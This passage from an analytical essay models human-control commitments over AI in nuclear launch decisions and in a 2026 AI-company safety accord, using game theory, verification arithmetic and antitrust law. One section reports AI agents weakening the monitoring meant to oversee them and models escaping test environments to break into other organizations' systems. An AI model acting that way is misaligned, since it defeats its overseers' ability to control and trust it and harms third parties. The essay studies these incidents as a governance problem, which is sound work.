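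The leaders who make these promises do have a known end date. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Biden left office two months after the Lima statement. If a leader cares only about what happens while in office, the reasoning that unravels cooperation in a game with a known last period applies to that leader. States can avoid this if officials, generals and legislators who stay longer have enough influence over policy. But a new government may not feel bound by a statement its predecessor never turned into a treaty.

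AI itself might also end the rivalry by giving one side a lasting advantage. If this is equally likely in every year, it simply lowers the discount factor. A 10 percent chance each year would limit the effective horizon to 10 years, even for a government that did not otherwise discount the future. Cooperation is harder to sustain if both sides expect the advantage to arrive around the same date, since they then have something close to a known last period. It is harder still if breaking the promise itself brings the advantage.

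The companies' accord could end differently, because its signatories acknowledge that its measures may eventually become law. That prospect would not unravel the agreement in the same way, since a company that expected the government to take over enforcement would still have a reason to comply.

### What can rivals see?

Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer or a program decided to launch, since the missile looks the same either way. Other evidence comes from procurement records, military exercises, leaks and defectors. A response within a second of a radar contact is strong evidence that nobody deliberated. But a person who approves every recommendation without reading it leaves much the same record as one who thinks each of them over, so the detection rate for that kind of breach may be barely higher than the false-alarm rate.

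Nobody knows either rate with much confidence. An intelligence agency would need to estimate them from past cases in which it later learned whether the other side had complied, and there are hardly any such cases for promises to keep humans in control. This rules out belief-free equilibria that depend on exact punishment probabilities. Strategies with strict incentives tolerate small mistakes about the error rates, but they don't help a government that can't tell whether the detection rate is 10 percent or 60 percent. The promises are also vaguely worded, so the two sides may disagree about whether something they both saw was a breach.

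For states, the evidence is mostly private. American analysts study China, Chinese analysts study the United States, and each side hides its findings to protect its sources. If one side misreads an exercise, that is little evidence of whether the other has misread something too, so the errors are probably close to independent. Ordinary trigger strategies fail in this case. A visible accident or a shared crisis would give both sides some common evidence.

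The incident channel could help if the two sides used it to report what they had seen. But with only two sides, there is no third party to receive a fine, so their reports would be hard to trust. The six companies are numerous enough to avoid this problem, and the accord commits them to meeting regularly.

Under the accord's terms as quoted, however, each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, and the company has no stated duty to show their findings to the other signatories, who need them. Each company will learn more about itself, but its rivals will still depend on rumors and public incidents. If the companies published the findings, or even a one-line verdict, they would have something close to a public signal.

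The monitor also has to be independent. In the models, signals come from a fixed random process that no interested party controls. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards to report informally to a White House office. If a government center helped check the companies, a White House with an interest in the result could influence what the center looked for and announced.

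### Can the parties punish, and then stop?

The obvious punishment is to do the same in return. In the nuclear case, this would mean automating one's own launch decisions, which would endanger the punisher as much as the offender, so the threat is hardly credible. The punishment would also be difficult to reverse. Unlike a player using the two-state strategy, an army that has retrained its officers and bought weapons designed to work without them cannot return to cooperation in the next period.

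Governments could instead punish each other elsewhere, for example with tariffs or restrictions on chip exports, which can be large or small and are easy to lift. But both governments already use these measures for other reasons. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. A rival already under sanctions has less to lose from breaking a promise, and it would be hard to tell whether a new restriction was a punishment for a breach. Bessent also presented the agreement as separate from the competition over AI. If the two sides keep it separate, they give up their most usable punishments.

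For the companies, punishment is the weakest part. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "police yourselves". A company that skipped its audit might lose customers or provoke Congress into passing a law. That law would bind all six companies, including those that had kept their word, much as a price war hurts every firm. As with other collective punishments, each company would weigh only its own small effect on the chance of a law being passed.

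### Does each party know what it did?

In every model so far, players know their own actions, but an organization that runs AI agents may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents during tests, as Mascellino describes. There is no sign that the companies chose any of these breaches.

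A state can be in the same position if a contractor automates a step in a targeting system and nobody tells the defense ministry. Information can also fail to reach the top of an organization. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

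The theory can account for some accidental breaches by including them in the false-alarm rate. Suppose a bad signal follows cooperation with probability α = 0.1 and a breach with probability β = 0.6. A 2 percent chance of an accidental breach in each period then raises a well-meaning party's probability of producing a bad signal from 0.10 to 0.11, which changes little. Cooperation also often survived accidental defections in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues.

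The larger change is that a party that cannot fully control whether its systems obey can choose only how carefully to supervise them, so it can promise only careful supervision. Suppose careful supervision limits breaches to 2 percent of periods and careless supervision lets them rise to 20 percent. Rivals then see a bad signal with probability 0.11 if supervision is careful and 0.20 if it is careless. The difference is 9 percentage points, compared with 50 for a party that deliberately breaks its promise in every period. The formula for joint punishment with a public signal gives a best payoff of about 0.39 in the standard game, down from 0.9.

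Companies are also tempted not to look for their own breaches, because a company that finds one has to disclose it or hide it, and can no longer honestly deny knowing of any. The accord's internal team and outside auditor deal with this problem directly, which may be their main value. They tell each company more about its own conduct, which it needs to know before anyone can hold it to a promise.

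### Models of arms control and deterrence

Political scientists have studied similar promises about weapons for decades. George Downs and David Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) examines states that try to influence each other's arming through their own restraint or buildup, with imperfect knowledge of what the other side is doing. Simple reciprocity is fragile in these conditions. If two players each copy what they think the other did last, and each independently misreads it at some fixed rate, however small, both will cooperate in only a quarter of rounds in the long run. In the standard game, this gives each player an average payoff of 0.5.

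In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), Downs and Rocke studied trade agreements between governments that don't know how much pressure domestic interest groups will put on them later. They concluded that penalties should be high enough to stop governments from routinely breaking the rules, but low enough that a government under extreme pressure will break them and accept the penalty. A government that expected a ruinous penalty might not sign at all. This is sensible advice for a company that occasionally has to skip a human review to contain a cyberattack, but bad advice for nuclear launches, because the promise to keep humans in control is meant for moments of extreme pressure.

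Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states arm so heavily when they could save money by agreeing not to. In their model, an agreement needs enough inspection to show each side is complying, but inspection also exposes a state's forces and makes the state easier to attack. If detecting cheating takes more inspection than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one. They found evidence of this trade-off in disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. Together, these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

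The trade-off looks especially severe for human control. To check that an officer must approve a launch, an inspector would have to study the procedures and communication links that carry the order, the same things an attacker would want to disable. Cartels that shared detailed sales figures took a similar but smaller risk. The companies have less to fear because ordinary confidentiality rules can reduce the risk of an auditor leaking trade secrets.

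*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, is about cyberattacks whose source is uncertain. Several potential attackers face one defender, who sees a noisy signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose there are two, equally likely to attack, and the signal is right about who attacked 80 percent of the time. When it points to the first, the defender is 80 percent sure that the first is guilty. If the second becomes three times as likely to attack as the first, the defender is only 57 percent sure after the same signal. The defender is then less likely to retaliate against the first, so the first becomes more aggressive.

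Better evidence can weaken deterrence in this model. Suppose a defender retaliates only when it is at least 70 percent sure that a suspect is guilty, and a signal makes it 75 percent sure. It retaliates every time it sees that signal. Now suppose better forensic work divides these cases into two equal groups, one where the defender is 95 percent sure and one where it is 55 percent sure. It retaliates only in the first group, so 37 percent of the attackers it used to punish now escape. Reducing false alarms, by contrast, always strengthens deterrence in the model. The defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, though the best policy does not always involve retaliating more after every signal.

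This defender punishes because it thinks someone is guilty, whereas players in a repeated game have to punish after a bad signal even when they are sure that nobody cheated. The defender's behavior is closer to how people behaved in the experiments, and probably to how governments behave. The model therefore doesn't require a long future relationship, but it does require a defender who wants to retaliate.

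*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) presents the most recent of these models, which fits the stag-hunt reading of human control. Two groups meet repeatedly, but each individual lives for only two periods and remembers only one noisy impression of what the other group did. Some groups are hostile and always fight. Normal groups prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other group will be peaceful too. For example, suppose the payoff is 1 for mutual peace, 0.5 for attacking a peaceful opponent, and −0.5 for being attacked while peaceful. A normal group then stays peaceful if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. If the payoff for being attacked while peaceful is −2 instead, it has to be at least 80 percent sure.

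Before the two individuals act, the older one can give up some payoff to send the younger one a private reassurance. If the sacrifice is too small, hostile groups also send the reassurance, so it is uninformative. If the sacrifice is too large, nobody sends it. In between, members of normal groups sometimes send it after an alarming impression and never after a good one, which makes conflicts between normal groups less likely to start.

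Once two normal groups are fighting, they stop only when someone mistakes an attack for peace. If people misread 5 percent of actions, a conflict lasts 20 periods on average, and if they misread 1 percent, it lasts 100. If there is any chance that reassurances leak to the public, one leaked success can establish permanent peace, and one leaked failure can establish permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favor public pledges only where audiences can be relied on to forgive after a success, and private channels otherwise.

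The model's assumption of short memories fits governments fairly well when they change every few years and inherit a general impression of a rival, but it fits intelligence agencies poorly because they keep files.

### Where the theory should not be used

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on a later period in which the other players can respond. If a state could use automated weapons to destroy its rival's ability to retaliate in a single attack, or if a company could gain a lead that no rival could overcome by removing human review once, no response would follow and no discount factor would make the promise credible. The parties would have to make the breach physically difficult or keep forces that could survive it. A promise about nuclear launches may hold only because both sides have such forces.

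Threatening to punish a developer also has no direct effect on an AI agent that doesn't care about the developer's profits. If the agent removes a safeguard on its own initiative, punishing the developer can encourage better supervision. But once the developer has done all it reasonably can, further punishment achieves nothing, and preventing the remaining breaches is an engineering problem.

Some breaches may leave no useful evidence. If an officer who approves everything automatically looks exactly like one who exercises judgment, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so detectability is zero. Under Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit, players then cannot sustain a promise that they would gain in the short run by breaking, however patient they are. Negotiators would do better to promise something that leaves evidence, such as a minimum delay before launch or a physical key that a person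 must turn.

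## A human-control commitment worked through with numbers

Suppose two rival states promise that a person will approve every decision of a certain kind, and that at least ten minutes will pass between a warning and any order that follows it. An observer can look for this delay. The payoffs are those of the standard game. Each state gets 1 if both keep the promise. If only one secretly automates, it gets 1.5 and its rival gets −0.5.

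All the figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a government would gain by automating such decisions or how often its rival would notice.

### One finding that both sides see

Suppose first that an inspectorate trusted by both states publishes one finding each period, either good or bad. The finding is bad 5 percent of the time when both states have complied (α = 0.05) and 20 percent of the time when one has cheated (β = 0.20), so the inspectorate misses four breaches in five. The formula for public signals gives the best payoff the states can reach when they punish each other jointly. The table shows how that payoff falls as the temptation g rises.

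| Gain from cheating g | Best symmetric payoff | Minimum δ | Effective horizon in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.976 | 41 |
| 3 | 0 | none | none |

The loss l does not affect these figures, but it must be greater than 1 when g is 2 and greater than 2 when g is 3. Otherwise the states would do at least as well by taking turns to cheat as by both keeping the promise.

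Even this poor inspectorate is good enough for states that care about the next five periods if the temptation is 0.5, but it is useless at a temptation of 3, however patient the states are. A breach raises the chance of a bad finding by only 15 percentage points, so each punishment would have to take away 3/0.15, or 20 periods' worth of cooperation. False alarms would impose that punishment on compliant states in one period out of 20, which would cancel everything they gain from cooperating.

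A crisis could quickly move the states down the table. At δ = 0.9, no joint punishment deters a gain above about 0.93, so a promise that holds in peacetime could fail once a faster response is worth twice as much as continued cooperation.

### Two services that keep their findings secret

Without the inspectorate, each state relies on its own intelligence service, which watches the other state with the same accuracy as before. The services' errors are independent, and neither side tells the other what it has found. An ordinary trigger strategy fails because each state would dismiss a bad signal as a false alarm. The two-state belief-free strategy also fails, because its formulas give a payoff of 0.833 against a partner in the Good state and 2.67 against a partner in the Bad state, so the punishment would be worth more than the reward.

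A partner in Bad cannot reward a state for keeping its officers in charge without also rewarding one that automates, as with the weaker signals in the earlier example. To offset the 0.5 per period that a state gives up by keeping its officers in charge, the reward for each good signal would have to be 0.5/0.15, or 3.33. A state that automated would still receive that reward 80 percent of the time, for an average of 2.67. With a shared finding, this problem doesn't arise because both states begin and end the punishment together, so neither has to cooperate alone.

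The construction works again when detection is better. In the next table, α stays at 0.05, and g and l stay at 0.5. The payoff against a Good partner is also the best symmetric payoff when the finding is shared.

| Detection rate β | Payoff against Good | Payoff against Bad | Minimum δ, private findings | Minimum δ, shared finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.833 | 2.67 | fails | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.900 | 1.40 | fails | 0.69 |
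| 0.40 | 0.929 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.944 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.967 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The exact condition is

β > [α(1 + g) + l]/(1 + l),

which is 0.383 here. Above that rate, secrecy costs the states patience but no payoff, and by a detection rate of 0.80 it costs them very little of either.

The loss l now affects how many breaches the services have to catch. If a state's loss from keeping officers in charge while the rival's software fires first is 2 instead of 0.5, they have to catch 69 percent. A state that mainly fears being the only one to keep the commitment therefore needs good intelligence, even if neither side is much tempted to cheat.

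### Waiting for more evidence

If the services can't improve their detection rate, they can count bad signals over a review of several periods before responding. The table applies the two-state strategy to whole reviews, again with α = 0.05 and β = 0.20. A state fails a review if it produces more bad signals than allowed.

| Periods in a review | Bad signals allowed | Payoff against Good | Payoff against Bad | Effective horizon needed |
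|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 2.67 | fails |
| 6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 17 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 25 |
| 52 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 107 |

Reviews restore cooperation, but they require states to be several times as patient as they would need to be with a shared finding. How long a horizon this means in practice depends on the length of a period. If the services learn something new every week, a horizon of 25 periods is about six months. If they learn something useful about a rival's command procedures only once a year, it is 25 years, and a 10 percent annual chance that the rivalry ends would by itself limit the horizon to 10 years. A shared finding could support the promise over 10 years, but none of these reviews could.

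Other strategies might do better with equally patient players. The general folk theorem doesn't provide them, because according to Iwasaki and colleagues its strategies need players who are almost completely patient. The reviews in the table, like the earlier ones, rely on independent errors.

### Making findings common

The states should get their evidence from a source they both see. At these error rates, a promise that fails when findings are private needs a horizon of only five periods when they are shared.

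However, inspection also exposes secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described. The states can limit this exposure by letting the inspectorate keep its notes confidential and publish only the verdict. The verdict is enough for the calculation, because both states respond to a single good or bad finding. They would still have to trust the inspectorate with the details.

Disclosure can also help a cheater, as it could have in the cartels that hid their members' sales figures from one another. Suppose the inspectorate can examine half of each state's command centers in a period, and a breach produces a bad finding 35 percent of the time at an examined center and 5 percent of the time elsewhere. A state that doesn't know which centers will be examined faces an average detection rate of 20 percent. If it learns the schedule, it can automate at the centers that won't be examined, where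 the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so no punishment can deter it. The inspectorate should therefore publish its verdicts but keep its schedule secret.

The two services could avoid inspection by telling each other what they have found, but when their errors are independent, comparing the reports gives neither side a reason to be honest.

### Pooling evidence

Each service can make its own finding more reliable by combining sources. Suppose it has eight independent sources, such as satellites, procurement records and observers at exercises. Each has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a detection rate of 0.20, and the service treats a period as bad if at least two of them raise an alarm. The combined false-alarm rate is then 0.06 and the detection rate 0.50. The two-state strategy works again without any shared finding, with a payoff of 0.93 and a required horizon of about four periods.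 Eight sources in one period are much more useful than one source over eight periods, because the state learns of a breach without a delay that its rival could exploit.

The rule for combining the sources matters as much as the number of sources. With four sources and a rule that a single alarm is enough, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.19 and the payoff falls to 0.77.

These gains disappear if the sources all make the same mistakes. Eight analysts who have all read the same intercepted message count as one source. Pooling also does not help detect a breach that no source can see, such as an officer who waits the full ten minutes and then approves whatever the software recommends.

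### Fixing tests and responses in advance

Like the cartel members in a price war, the states have to respond to a bad finding even if they think it is a false alarm. A government will be inclined to let it pass, because even if it had put the chance of cheating at 5 percent beforehand, a bad finding would raise that chance to only 17 percent. The states therefore need to agree on what counts as a bad finding, and how they will respond to it, before one occurs.

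A cheater can learn to work around a fixed test. For example, a state that knows the inspectorate measures the delay before an order can automate the decision and program in the delay. A fixed response designed for a temptation of 0.5 also becomes too weak as software improves and the temptation grows. Scheduled revisions would help with both problems, though they would give each side regular chances to argue for a looser test.

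### Recovering from false alarms

Suppose the states have an effective horizon of 10 periods and use the shared finding. If the first bad finding ends the promise permanently, each expects a payoff of 0.69. If they suspend the promise for six periods and then resume it, each expects 0.83, nearly the most they can get. Under either rule, cooperation lasts an average of 20 periods before a false alarm interrupts it. In the long run, the promise is in force about 77 percent of the time with suspensions, while under the permanent rule a false alarm eventually ends it for good.

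Ending punishment after a fixed period weakens deterrence. A five-period suspension would be too short to deter a gain of 0.5 from cheating, and a six-period suspension deters gains only up to about 0.52, while permanent punishment deters gains up to 0.93. States that expect a severe crisis might reasonably choose permanent punishment for its stronger deterrence, even though it makes the commitment more fragile.

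This is also the reason to avoid irreversible punishments. A state that retaliates by automating its own launch decisions makes the punishment permanent, even if it didn't intend to, and over ten periods there is a 40 percent chance that a false alarm will lead it to do so. It could later reverse a suspension of trade licenses or technical cooperation.

The mild measures may be too weak to deter defection. To deter a gain of 0.5 at these error rates, each punishment has to impose a loss of 0.5/0.15, or 3.3 periods' worth of cooperation. A sanction that reduces its target's payoff by 0.2 per period imposes a discounted total loss of only 1.8 at δ = 0.9, even if it lasts forever. The states would need reversible measures that are about twice as severe, or better detection. At a detection rate of 0.50, a loss of 1.1 periods' worth of cooperation is enough.

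### When the parties are companies

The same arithmetic holds for two AI companies that promise human approval before their systems take certain actions. They too would do best to share findings and agree on responses, but doing so would run into antitrust law. Competition authorities have spent decades trying to stop rivals from exchanging evidence about each other's conduct and agreeing on how to punish cheats, because cartels rely on both.

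In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) lists four features that would make a joint pause in AI development effective, and argues that each also helps to prove that competitors had made an agreement. The table compares these features with the practices of the cartels described earlier.

| Feature | In a human-control promise | In a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A person approves certain decisions | Each member keeps to a quota or an agreed price |
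| Notification | Companies report breaches to each other | Members report their sales |
| Verification | An outside auditor checks the approvals | An accounting firm audits the sales figures |
| Consequences | The others suspend the promise | The others start a price war or demand compensation |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. These include agreements to limit output, and a pause looks very much like one. A promise of human approval is probably easier to defend, since it concerns who makes a decision, not how much anyone sells. But if approval delays new products, a plaintiff could describe the promise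 as an agreement to slow down.

Safety may not count as a defense even under the rule of reason. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

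He compares three versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal agreement carries the most risk. In the third version, whose risk falls between the two, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is more defensible than a formal agreement, though one company's failure still restricts another's output. It is also the closest of the three to a shared public finding.

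### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together and put more effort into safety. To address the legal risk, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Altman added that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

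Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

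The alleged agreement was weak by the standards of the theory. Huamani describes public expressions of support, with no shared evidence and no penalty for a company that continued at full speed. If such statements are enough to bring a lawsuit, companies will be even more reluctant to add the auditing and penalties that would make a promise credible.

The request for a waiver met resistance in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration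 dismissed the idea as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Earlier in the year, however, senators had sought a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### What antitrust experts advise

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a specific plan before they carry it out. One expert thought a standard-setting body could deal with safety under existing law. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major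 developers had already shown they would not put safety first. Only one expert was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

The experts disagreed about how much existing law can do. Some were confident that the rule of reason could distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. One objected that this would require weighing competition against safety, which the engineers' case may forbid and which the authorities lack the expertise to do. That expert wanted guidance instead of a statute because guidance is easier to change as the technology develops.

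Opinions varied more outside the panel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

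The theory supports this suspicion, because an auditor, a regular verdict and an agreed punishment can enforce agreements other than safety commitments. Companies that could detect and punish a missing human approval could use the same meetings to detect and punish a price cut. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

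### Cooperation the law might allow

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes two existing statutes that offer partial models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 cybersecurity law exempts competitors from antitrust law when they share information about threats. Felstead suggests extending the research act to cover temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger, and the cybersecurity law to cover risks from advanced AI models.

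New guidelines could come sooner than a new law. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged the agencies to include clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Guidelines would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

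Judging by the numerical example, the companies would need to exchange little information. For each company, an auditor could publish a single verdict on whether people had approved the decisions they were supposed to approve. It could keep launch dates, prices and technical details confidential, which would also give a would-be cheater less information to exploit. Rivals would see the same verdict at the same time, so each could decide for itself whether to keep the promise. Felstead notes that a purely unilateral decision lacks the agreement that a Section 1 case requires. But the companies could not safely discuss how long a suspension should last, so they might not all resume together.

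A law requiring human approval would avoid most of this. Companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, and the government would impose the penalties, so rivals would not have to punish each other. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem but the least likely in the near term.
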